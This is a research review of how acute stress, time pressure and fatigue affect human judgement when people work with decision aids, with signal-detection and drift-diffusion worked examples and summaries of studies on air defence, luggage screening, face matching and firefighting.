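# Stress, time pressure and human judgement with AI decision aids: what the evidence shows

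## How judgement with a decision aid is scored

A decision aid is any system, with or without machine learning, that gives a person information or a recommendation while the person makes the decision. Air-defence crews, radiologists, pilots and baggage screeners work with such aids, often in a hurry and sometimes frightened or short of sleep. Psychologists and engineers study how those conditions affect a person's judgement, and whether the aid then helps or harms. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they score performance, because an operator can become far worse at catching the aid's mistakes while the average result hardly changes.

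An air-defence operator might have about ten seconds to accept or reject a system's label of a track as hostile. Accepting the label clears the crew to fire. If the label is right, accepting it stops an attacker and rejecting it lets the attacker through. If it is wrong, accepting it may bring down an airliner and rejecting it spares one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, base their analysis of AI-assisted decisions on these four outcomes, in which the advice is right or wrong and the person follows or overrides it. Counting the outcomes requires ground truth, the independently established correct answer. Experimenters write it into their test cases, but people in live operations often lack it.

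### Stress, haste, fatigue and workload

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand. It raises heart rate and levels of cortisol, a hormone that can be measured in saliva. Experimenters induce it by asking volunteers to give a speech and do mental arithmetic before an unsmiling panel, or to hold a hand in ice water. Time pressure means having less time for a decision than a person would choose to take, and a tight deadline produces it. Fatigue is reduced alertness from lost sleep, the hour of the day or long work on one task. Experimenters produce it by keeping volunteers awake overnight or having them watch the same dull screen for hours. Workload is how much the task demands of the person at once, and a second task or a more crowded screen increases it.

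Outside the laboratory these strains overlap. A short deadline can make the heart race, and a tired operator finds the same ten tracks harder work. The usual measure of workload, a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, makes the strains harder to separate. One of its six ratings is time demand, so haste can raise the workload score even when nothing else about the task has changed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list time limits, task difficulty, workload and stress as separate influences, and say they may strengthen or weaken a person's tendency to over-rely on a machine. That seems the right starting assumption. To tell which strain made judgement worse, an experiment has to change one and measure the others.

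A deadline also doesn't prove that people were under time pressure. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, gave students two seconds to sort shapes into ellipses and circles, sometimes with a suggestion from an aid. Fewer than 1% of answers took less than 0.1 seconds or more than 1.5 seconds, so the limit can have rushed hardly anyone. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave participants 60 seconds to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Correct decisions took 13 to 18 seconds on average. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effects of haste.

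Time pressure can impair judgement before a person starts to weigh the evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists too little viewing time, poor interfaces, and gaps in attention or training among the reasons an overseer fails to notice a relevant cue. For example, an operator who never saw the track's altitude cannot check the label against it.

### What the aid leaves to the person

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the console, an aid that covers only the early stages might draw the track against the civil air corridors and leave the operator to identify it. An aid that recommends puts the word "hostile" on the screen and waits for the operator to respond. A third kind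 of system fires when a countdown ends unless the operator stops it.

Military usage has a phrase for this last arrangement, "human on the loop". The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes it, covers weapons that operators can override but that need no further input from them after activation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less by how sophisticated the technology is. (The wording may have changed: CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.)

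If an operator runs out of time with an aid that only recommends, no shot is fired, whereas a system that acts unless stopped goes ahead with its choice, right or wrong. The same slowness therefore produces opposite errors in the two arrangements, and a result from one does not apply to the other without further argument.

### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is following an aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. An operator commits the first by accepting a false "hostile" label, and the second by overlooking an attacking aircraft because the system left it unlabelled. An experiment that shows people only the tracks the system has flagged can detect errors of commission but not errors of omission.

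Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person rejects an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. An experienced person who is right 95% of the time and overrules an aid that is right 75% of the time is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. Researchers have to know how well the person would have done alone to establish aversion.

Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, give two reasons why people turn down an aid that could help them. People tend to expect machines to be flawless, so they lose too much trust in the aid each time they see it make a mistake. They also overestimate their own skill. In one experiment that the review describes, the aid was right 75% of the time for everyone, but the experimenters told some participants 60%, others 75% and others 90%. Participants who were told the true figure still underestimated the aid's accuracy,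 and those who were told 90% gave the most accurate estimates.

Schoeffer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and they note that time limits, perceived risk or self-confidence can lead people to rely on an aid more or less than they trust it. A hurried operator, for example, may accept a label they doubt because checking it would take too long. Reliance therefore has to be measured by counting decisions rather than inferred from trust questionnaires.

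Even that count can mislead, because an operator who accepts a correct label may have been persuaded by it or may have already reached the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only when a person's first answer differed from the advice. This method requires people to answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. The objection is hard to address when someone has ten seconds to decide, since recording a first answer would take up the time under study. Most experiments on hurried decisions can therefore measure only whether the final answer was right.

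### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose the operator calls too many friendly tracks hostile. The operator may be bad at telling the two apart, or may tell them apart well and lean towards "hostile" whenever there is doubt. More training might cure the one and a change of instructions the other. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with radar and faint sounds, gives each its own number. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells targets from non-targets, apart from any general leaning towards yes or no. That leaning is the response bias, and the criterion c measures it. With H as the share of hostile tracks that the operator calls hostile, and F as the share of friendly tracks that the operator calls hostile,

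d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Suppose one operator calls 84% of hostile tracks and 16% of friendly tracks hostile, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second operator, also invented, calls 93% and 31% hostile, which gives the same d′ but a c of −0.5, meaning that this operator needs less evidence to say "hostile". The two distinguish hostile from friendly tracks equally well, but the second calls nearly twice as many friendly tracks hostile.

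An aid can shift a person's criterion (c) without changing their sensitivity (d′). In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided, some received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But all the groups that received recommendations said yes on less evidence than the unaided group did, while the group that only explored evidence had a criterion close to the unaided group's. The exploring group also took longest, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but showed the same shift in criterion. The participants were lay people doing word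 puzzles, with ten test trials each, so a study of operators at a console should use the same method but not assume a shift of the same size.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory by treating a faulty output from the machine as the signal. A hit is then an override of wrong advice, and a false alarm is an override of right advice. This closely fits the task of accepting or rejecting an aid's advice.

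### Person alone, aid alone, person with aid

Any claim that an aid helps requires three scores on the same kind of case: the person alone, the aid alone, and the person with the aid. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments that reported all three. On average, people with an aid did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without one, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the aid alone.

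Two of their cases show how much the verdict depends on the comparison. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the aid alone 73% and people with the aid 69%, so the combination beat people alone but not the aid alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the aid alone again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the aid. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that beating the unaided person is easy when the aid is more accurate than the person, because anyone can do it by agreeing with the aid every time.

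The poor average result may be partly due to how researchers design experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Results tended to be better with such feedback, though the comparison is between different studies and the evidence is tentative. A trained crew has had more chance to learn an aid's weaknesses than a volunteer who uses it for half an hour.

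A study of strain needs more than three scores. It must test people with and without the aid, both when calm and under strain, because the aid may help more under strain simply by compensating for a person's much poorer judgement.

### The team-accuracy formula

The person with the aid can reach a correct decision by accepting right advice or by overriding wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues add up the two shares to get final accuracy. Written as rates, the sum is:

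team accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × d

Here r is the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its advice is right. The chance that the person decides correctly when the aid is right is a. The error-catching rate, d, is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person still decides correctly. (It is a plain proportion, unlike d′.)

Suppose an aid labels tracks correctly 90% of the time. An unhurried operator accepts 95% of the right labels and catches 50% of the wrong ones, so accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 90.5%. Now suppose haste makes the operator more inclined to agree with the aid, so that they accept 98% of the right labels and catch 20% of the wrong ones. Accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 90.2%.

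| Per 1,000 tracks (invented) | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 855 | 882 |
| Right labels rejected | 45 | 18 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 905 | 902 |

Average accuracy has fallen by three decisions in a thousand, while the number of wrong labels that the operator accepts has risen from 50 to 80. At 90% reliability, right labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a gain of one point in a offsets a loss of nine points in d. The more reliable the aid, the less a loss in d lowers the average. The average also treats all errors as equal, even when one kind can cause an airliner to crash.

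When the same invented figures are scored with Langer and colleagues' version of signal detection, the operator's d′ for spotting bad labels drops from about 1.6 to 1.2 under time pressure, meaning they are worse at telling good labels from bad. Their c also rises from 0.8 to 1.4, meaning they are more reluctant to override.

Suppose too that this operator, working alone, would score 80% when unhurried and 65% when hurried. The aid then adds 10.5 points in the unhurried condition and 25.2 in the hurried one. One could truthfully report both that the aid helps most when time is short and that haste has severely weakened the human check. When hurried, the operator adds almost nothing to the 90% that the aid would have scored by itself.

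The formula also shows that the person improves accuracy only when the errors they catch, (1 − r) × d, outnumber the correct labels they reject, r × (1 − a). An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad never improves accuracy on average. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an aid that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows it at random 70% of the time. Together they are right 58% of the time.

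Real data can show the same trade-off. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but had a lower error-catching rate (35.4% against 43.8%). The signal detection formulas give the two groups nearly the same d′ for spotting bad advice, about 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The fuller display mostly made people agree with the AI more often. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, and because nobody judged the cars unaided, the experiment doesn't show whether the AI helped them.

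The drop in error-catching in that study is uncertain because each participant saw only about four wrong verdicts. Studies of reliable aids share this problem because the aids make few errors. A 90% reliable aid makes ten errors in a hundred trials. An operator who catches 50% of errors in the long run will catch three or fewer of those ten about one time in six, and an operator who catches 20% in the long run will catch three or more about one time in three. Researchers can test more people, or run longer sessions and risk tiring them. They can also make the aid err more often, but then people may treat it differently. In Gegoff and colleagues' study, participants using the more detailed of two displays rejected 76% of wrong plans from a 65% reliable aid and 65% of wrong plans from a 90% reliable aid. The gap disappeared with the plainer display.

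## What stress and haste do to judgement without an aid

How much an aid can help someone under strain depends first on how much the strain worsens their unaided judgement. The invented operator above was 15 points less accurate when rushed. In experiments, acute stress has mostly caused smaller losses, which vary with the task and with how many minutes have passed since the stressful event.

### The two phases of the stress response

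A threat sets off a fast and a slow response in the body. In the fast response, nerves prompt the adrenal glands to release adrenaline, and levels of a related chemical, noradrenaline, rise in the blood and brain. Heart rate and sweating increase within seconds and return to normal within minutes of the threat's end, according to *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025). In the slow response, the brain uses other hormones to signal the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which makes stored energy available. *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (Weckesser, Grosskopf and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier measurements in which cortisol starts to enter the bloodstream after about 15 minutes, by which time noradrenaline has returned to its earlier level. Cortisol then stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after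 the stressor ends.

An operator who has ten seconds to judge a sudden threat therefore decides during the fast phase, before cortisol rises. Both experiments tested people for about an hour after the stressor ended, so their results apply better to an operator who had a bad scare half an hour earlier.

### Memory, self-control and habit

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields and colleagues, 2016) pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between stressed and unstressed people in standard deviations. A negative value means stress made performance worse.

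| Ability | Example at the console | Effect of stress (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeping a track's altitude in mind while reading its speed | −0.20 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule when the situation changes | −0.30 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring tracks that don't matter | −0.21 |
| Response inhibition | Stopping a hand already on its way to the button | +0.30 |

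An effect of −0.20 is small, putting the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. The loss of working memory came almost entirely from tasks with a heavy memory load, where g was −0.30. With lighter loads g was −0.05, which chance could explain. The flexibility estimate comes from only six experiments with 280 people, and its 95% interval runs from −0.58 to −0.02.

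The evidence for the apparent gain in stopping an action is weaker still. Across all the inhibition tasks, the effect is close to zero (g = −0.08), and the gain appears only when researchers sort the tasks into two kinds. In a commentary on the meta-analysis, Dang (2017) argued that many tasks were sorted wrongly. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the sorting followed earlier research.

A much larger experiment then found the opposite. Weckesser and colleagues had 303 young men alternate between holding a hand in ice water and counting backwards from 2043 in steps of 17. The same men did a mild version a week before or after. In one of the tests that followed, they sorted digits as odd or even but had to hold back their response whenever a red circle appeared. They took longer to stop themselves after the stressful version, though stress explained only about 0.1% of the variation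 in stopping times. Stress had no detectable effect on how accurately they switched between tasks or how well they spotted digits in a rapid stream.

Other studies, however, link stress to some improvements in task-switching and attention. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023) reports a brief improvement. In *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* (2025), some scores improved after a military parachute jump, although the tests required fairly simple skills, such as searching for items in sequence.

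Timing may account for part of the disagreement. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, report that stress harms working memory mainly in the first 10 minutes afterwards and again after 25 minutes. The later effect is consistent with *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (2025), in which stress interfered with remembering a planned action only when people had that task in the second half of the session.

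But cortisol can't be the whole explanation. Shields and colleagues compared stress with cortisol taken as a drug. The drug impaired working memory at first and improved it after about an hour, whereas the harm from stress kept growing. Weckesser and colleagues gave some of the men in their study cortisol or a drug that prolongs the action of noradrenaline. Saliva samples showed that the drugs had worked, but neither changed how stress affected performance.

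Many psychologists hold that stress moves people from deliberate choice to habit. This idea owes much to two experiments by Schwabe and Wolf (2009, 2010). Volunteers learned which symbols to click for chocolate milk and which for orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Calm volunteers lost interest in the drink that matched their food and clicked for it less, but stressed volunteers kept clicking for it. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments with larger samples and could not reproduce the result. Their calm volunteers also kept clicking for the unwanted drink, which left no deliberate behaviour for stress to disrupt, so the replications weaken the original finding but do not refute it.

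Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, trained 129 people on key presses for nearly 800 trials, then asked for presses that sometimes clashed with the training. Stress did not detectably change how much the old habit interfered with the new presses, and the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

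Some evidence still supports the shift. In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022), brain recordings from stressed learners showed weaker traces of the outcomes of their actions and stronger traces of the responses themselves. *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* (2017) found the effect only in choices that followed a bad result.

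More of these findings fit a narrower claim, that stress impairs choices that depend heavily on working memory. In *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning*, stressed people used sophisticated strategies less but handled simple ones as well as before. Stress also does not make people impulsive in every kind of choice. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled experiments on choosing between a small sum now and a larger one later, and found no effect. Another meta-analysis, summarised in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, covered decisions under uncertainty and found that stress had an effect only where taking more risks and chasing rewards was a losing strategy.

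### Stress in a complex decision

Most of these tests isolate one mental ability, but a real decision draws on several at once. Doroc and colleagues chose a problem that requires memory, attention and planning together and has a provably right answer. Each of their 42 participants, mostly university students, came to the laboratory twice, on average four days apart.

On one visit, participants took the Trier Social Stress Test. They had five minutes to prepare a speech applying for a dream job, then gave up their notes and spoke for five minutes to two supposed experts in lab coats, who filmed the speech and gave no feedback. They then spent five minutes counting down aloud from 2047 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. On the other visit, they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15, with nobody watching.

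After each version they tackled 72 knapsack problems. The screen showed eight items, each with a weight and a value, and the participant had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any selection could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Formally, with weights w, values v, limit c and target p, the question is whether there is a set S of items for which

Σw ≤ c and Σv ≥ p, summing over the items in S.

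In one example the target was $158 and the limit 80 kg. The answer is yes, because five of the items together weigh 75 kg and are worth $165. No permitted selection is worth more, so the target is $7 below the best attainable value. Dividing that gap by $224, the total value of all eight items, gives a score of 0.03. The experimenters used problems with scores near 0.03 as the hard ones and those near 0.10 as the easy ones.

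The main analysis covers the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose. They solved 90% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones. For each standard deviation of extra cortisol, accuracy fell by 1.7 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.1), and the drop was about the same on easy and hard problems. Across all 41 people with usable data, accuracy dropped mainly on hard problems, but that pattern appeared with only one of three measures of stress.

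The experimenters found a larger effect in an analysis they had not planned. Participants used the full 40 seconds on 36% of problems. On those problems, an extra standard deviation of cortisol was associated with a loss of 4.5 points. On the rest, the loss was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Much of the damage came from answering "no" too readily. When stressed participants ran out of time, they were right on 57% of the problems that had a solution and 79% of those that had none, compared with 73% and 76% in the calm session. With a solvable problem as the target, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 1.0 under stress and 1.3 when calm, and a c of about 0.3 under stress and close to 0 when calm. Stressed participants were therefore worse at telling the two kinds of problem apart and also leaned towards "no". A tentative explanation comes from eye tracking. Stressed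 participants who ran out of time looked at more of the items and spent less time on each, which is the reverse of the narrowed attention that one theory of stress predicts. Only the difference in the number of items viewed held up in a fuller statistical analysis.

The team has given three different accounts of what time pressure contributed. The earlier conference abstract, *Acute stress impairs performance in a computationally hard cognitive task*, reports that stress impairs decisions whatever their difficulty, and it does not mention time pressure. The published paper reports the small average loss and labels the time-pressure result exploratory. In *Stressed and rushed?*, a summary for the public, Doroc (2026) writes that stress alone had "little to no effect", but that accuracy on solvable problems dropped from 83% to 57% when time pressure was added.

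The paper's version is more reliable, because the drop from 83% to 57% compares stressed answers at the deadline with answers given in good time. It therefore includes the harm from running out of time, which participants also suffered when calm. After allowing for that, the paper puts the extra loss under stress at 18 points. The experimenters also didn't control who ran out of time. Everyone had the same 40 seconds, and people tend to use all of that time on problems that are already going badly. A proper test of stress and time pressure together would have to randomly assign short and long deadlines to both stressed and calm people. Doroc mentions follow-up studies that aim to replicate the result.

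### Why haste costs accuracy

Even a perfectly calm person makes more mistakes in a hurry. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, explains this by treating a quick two-way choice as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at 0. The evidence pushes it towards the right answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s knocks it up and down. If the tally reaches +b first, the person gives the right answer. If it reaches −b first, they give the wrong one. The results are

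accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv/s²))

average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv/s²)

With s fixed at 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

| Person | Bound b | Drift v | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Unhurried | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Unhurried, with poorer evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hurried expert | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.19 |

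A hurried person lowers b, the amount of evidence they require before deciding. Lowering b from 1 to 0.5 reduces decision time by 70% but cuts accuracy from 88% to 73%, which is the speed-accuracy trade-off. Raising b brings diminishing returns, since going from 1 to 2 adds ten percentage points of accuracy but makes the decision take two and a half times as long.

Poorer evidence can lower accuracy as much as settling too early does, but it makes the person slower. Experimenters can therefore use response times to distinguish someone who settled too early from someone who struggled to make sense of what they saw. The stressed students look more like people who struggled, since they ran out of time more often and were no faster on the other problems. The comparison is loose, because Ratcliff's model is meant for choices that take a second or so, and a knapsack problem takes half a minute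 of reasoning. Under the model, stress and a deadline might also do more harm together, because someone who gathers evidence slowly is more often still undecided when time runs out and then has to guess.

### Experts who decide fast

The last row of the table describes an expert who gets twice as much information from each moment of looking. This expert can halve b and still be right 88% of the time, while taking a quarter as long as the unhurried person.

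Researchers in naturalistic decision making, who study how people decide in their real work, have tried to explain how experts manage this. One of them, Gary Klein, interviewed American fireground commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of an action that suited it, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they foresaw no problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. His evidence came largely from the commanders' own recollections, which are a poor guide to how often fast recognition goes wrong.

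In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on the errors of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuitive judgements. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with clear feedback. Recognition fails when either is missing. It also fails when a rare case looks like a common one, and the expert may feel as confident as usual. An air-defence crew, for example, might track thousands of airliners and never see a real attack, so it would have no practice at recognising one.

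Firefighters' use of standard procedures shows that even experienced people can find it hard to adapt the way they make decisions to the incident. British guidance tells incident commanders to follow set procedures at routine incidents but lets them depart from these in certain circumstances, such as to save a life. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) put 43 commanders, with an average of nearly 23 years' service, through two simulated incidents of about half an hour each.

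In one case, five children had fallen down a remote sinkhole. Procedure was to wait for a specialist rescue team, but the danger to life allowed a commander to send a firefighter down at once, even with equipment that could lower a person but not raise one. In the other, a fire was burning in a single flat in a tower block and nobody was in danger. Procedure called for two crews, one to fight the fire and one to protect the first crew's escape route, and nothing justified leaving out the second.

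The guidance allowed commanders to depart from procedure at the sinkhole but not at the fire, yet only 10 of the 43 commanders did so at the sinkhole and 23 did so at the fire. Just five used their discretion as the guidance intends, departing from procedure only at the sinkhole. Blood samples also indicated that the sinkhole was more stressful, showing a stress response after it and none after the fire. However, the commanders' own ratings of stress rose in both incidents and differed clearly at only one of four checks.

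Butler and colleagues suggest that stress made the commanders fall back on rules at the sinkhole. That would fit the habit theory, but it does not explain why more than half of them broke the rules at the calmer incident. Familiarity could explain both results. Commanders who have dealt with many small fires may believe they know when a shortcut is safe. Few have seen children trapped in a sinkhole, so they may have turned to the written procedure because they had no similar experience to draw on. To separate stress from familiarity, researchers would have to compare calm and stressed commanders at the same incident.

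## What time pressure does to the use of an aid

People in a hurry may check an aid's advice less carefully and so accept more of it when it is wrong. Time pressure may also make a good aid more useful, because people become less accurate when they hurry and the aid does not. These predictions can both be true, because the first is about how often people catch the aid's errors and the second is about how much the aid improves average accuracy.

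Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model shows how both could come true. Suppose the aid's advice gives the tally of evidence a head start of z towards accepting that advice. With the bound b, drift v and noise s as before, the results are

share of right advice accepted = [1 − exp(−2v(b + z)/s²)] / [1 − exp(−4bv/s²)]

share of wrong advice overridden = [1 − exp(−2v(b − z)/s²)] / [1 − exp(−4bv/s²)]

With v and s both 1, a head start of 0.25 and an aid that is right 90% of the time, the formulas give:

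| Invented example | Unhurried (b = 1) | Hurried (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the aid | 88% | 73% |
| Right advice accepted | 94% | 90% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 79% | 46% |
| Accuracy with the aid | 92% | 85% |

The head start covers a quarter of the distance to a decision for the unhurried person and half of it for the hurried one. The aid therefore raises accuracy by 4 percentage points for the unhurried person and 12 for the hurried one, even though the hurried person overrides wrong advice far less often. With the aid, the hurried person still scores below the 90% that the aid would have scored alone.

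People might give advice either more weight or less when they hurry. Few experiments test people with and without the aid, under both short and long deadlines, and include enough wrong advice to show how often people catch it.

### Whether an aid offsets the cost of haste

Airport baggage screeners work fast and often have software to help them. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments that simulated the job. Some participants inspected X-ray images of luggage without an aid, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. Everyone had 4.5 seconds for some images and 9 seconds for others.

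In the first experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and the shorter time limit reduced performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection but before the final decision, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working without an aid. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment by making people defer to a good aid, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

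Two later experiments gave a more favourable result. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2024) had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people working alone but not of those with the aid. It made no difference whether the time limit varied between images or stayed the same for a whole block. Even so, people with the aid always had lower sensitivity than the aid itself.

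The aid's reliability can't by itself explain why the studies differ, because the luggage experiments also included a highly reliable aid. A likelier explanation is how far people leaned on it. Suppose a person adopts the aid's answer in a share w of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right with probability p. If the aid's reliability is r, then

team accuracy = w × r + (1 − w) × p

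This is a special case of the earlier team-accuracy formula, with an error-catching rate of (1 − w) × p. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a person's own accuracy drops from 85% to 70% under time pressure. If w stays at 0.5, team accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%, because half of the decisions rest on the person's hurried judgement. If time pressure raises w from 0.5 to 0.8, team accuracy stays at 90%, below the aid's 95%, but the error-catching rate drops from 42.5% without time pressure to 14% with it.

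The letter search seems to be the case in which w rises. Mouse tracking showed that participants searched less of the image when hurried, and less when they had the aid, so they seem to have followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Steady average performance under time pressure may therefore be a bad sign if the person is there to catch the aid's mistakes.

In the luggage task where advice came first, people probably kept trusting their own inspection, which haste had made worse. When the advice came afterwards, people may have deferred to it because they knew they had not finished looking. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

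Relying on an aid also has to be worthwhile. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per image, and half of each person's 240 images came with advice that was right 85% of the time. Participants could see only part of the image at once, through a small window they moved with the mouse. Accuracy was 90.4% with the longer limit and 83.7% with the shorter one, and the aid did not detectably change the size of that drop. People were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3% against 86.3%), so they had little reason to rely on it more when hurried, and there was no sign that they did.

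Rieger and colleagues suggest that their deadline may also have been too mild, citing earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues in which much tighter limits did increase reliance. The design of the Rieger experiment limits what it can show about missed weapons. The aid overlooked a weapon only twice per participant. If time ran out before a participant answered, the image counted as "no threat", so some of the extra misses under time pressure may be images that people never answered.

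Face matching, or checking whether a passport photograph shows the person holding it, provides better evidence that an aid is more useful when people are short of time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

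First answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds of viewing and 68% after ten. Final answers were right 77.6% and 79.8% of the time, so the system's advice narrowed the accuracy gap between the two viewing times from about five percentage points to two. People also changed their answers more often after the two-second view (17.7% of pairs against 14.8%), though not necessarily because they had become more deferential. Hua and colleagues note that the hurried first answers were wrong more often, which gave people more disagreements with the system to resolve.

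The time limit in this experiment applied only to viewing the faces. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so they had poorer evidence but no need to decide quickly. An earlier version with an easier set of faces produced the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

### Whether hurried people accept more wrong advice

The same experiment tested whether haste makes people accept more of the system's errors, but the result was inconclusive. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced accuracy by 44% after a two-second view and by 31% after a ten-second view. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so chance could explain the difference.

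People switched to match the system in roughly 30% of cases when they had called their first answer a guess, and in 7% when they had called it definite. These rates were nearly the same whether the system was right or wrong.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people many more bad recommendations to catch. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens, using a list of rules to choose the best of five medicines for each alien's symptoms. The aid recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so the aid's accuracy was 70%.

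In the larger of two experiments, 316 people treated aliens for 20 minutes. Half of them saw a clock that gave them a minute per alien and changed colour as time ran out, but they could still answer late. Over-reliance here means the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant adopted.

| Form of help | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock |
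|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown at once | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Both predictions held in this experiment. Advice shown immediately raised accuracy by 11 points without time pressure and by 23 points with it. Time pressure also increased over-reliance on that advice by 18 points (p = 0.008). Among people with the aid, accuracy fell by only three points under time pressure, so someone who looked only at that figure might have concluded that haste did little harm.

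The 11 and 23 points are rough estimates, because the groups without help had only about 20 people each. Over-reliance is not quite the reverse of the error-catching rate, because someone who adopts a second-best medicine is half right, and someone who rejects a bad recommendation may still choose another bad medicine.

Unlike the luggage screeners, these participants were more accurate than the aid alone, even when hurried. The aid gave a reason for each recommendation, and the screen showed everything needed to check that reason. But when Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in half by over-reliance, only the half that over-relied less was more accurate than both the aid alone and the people without help.

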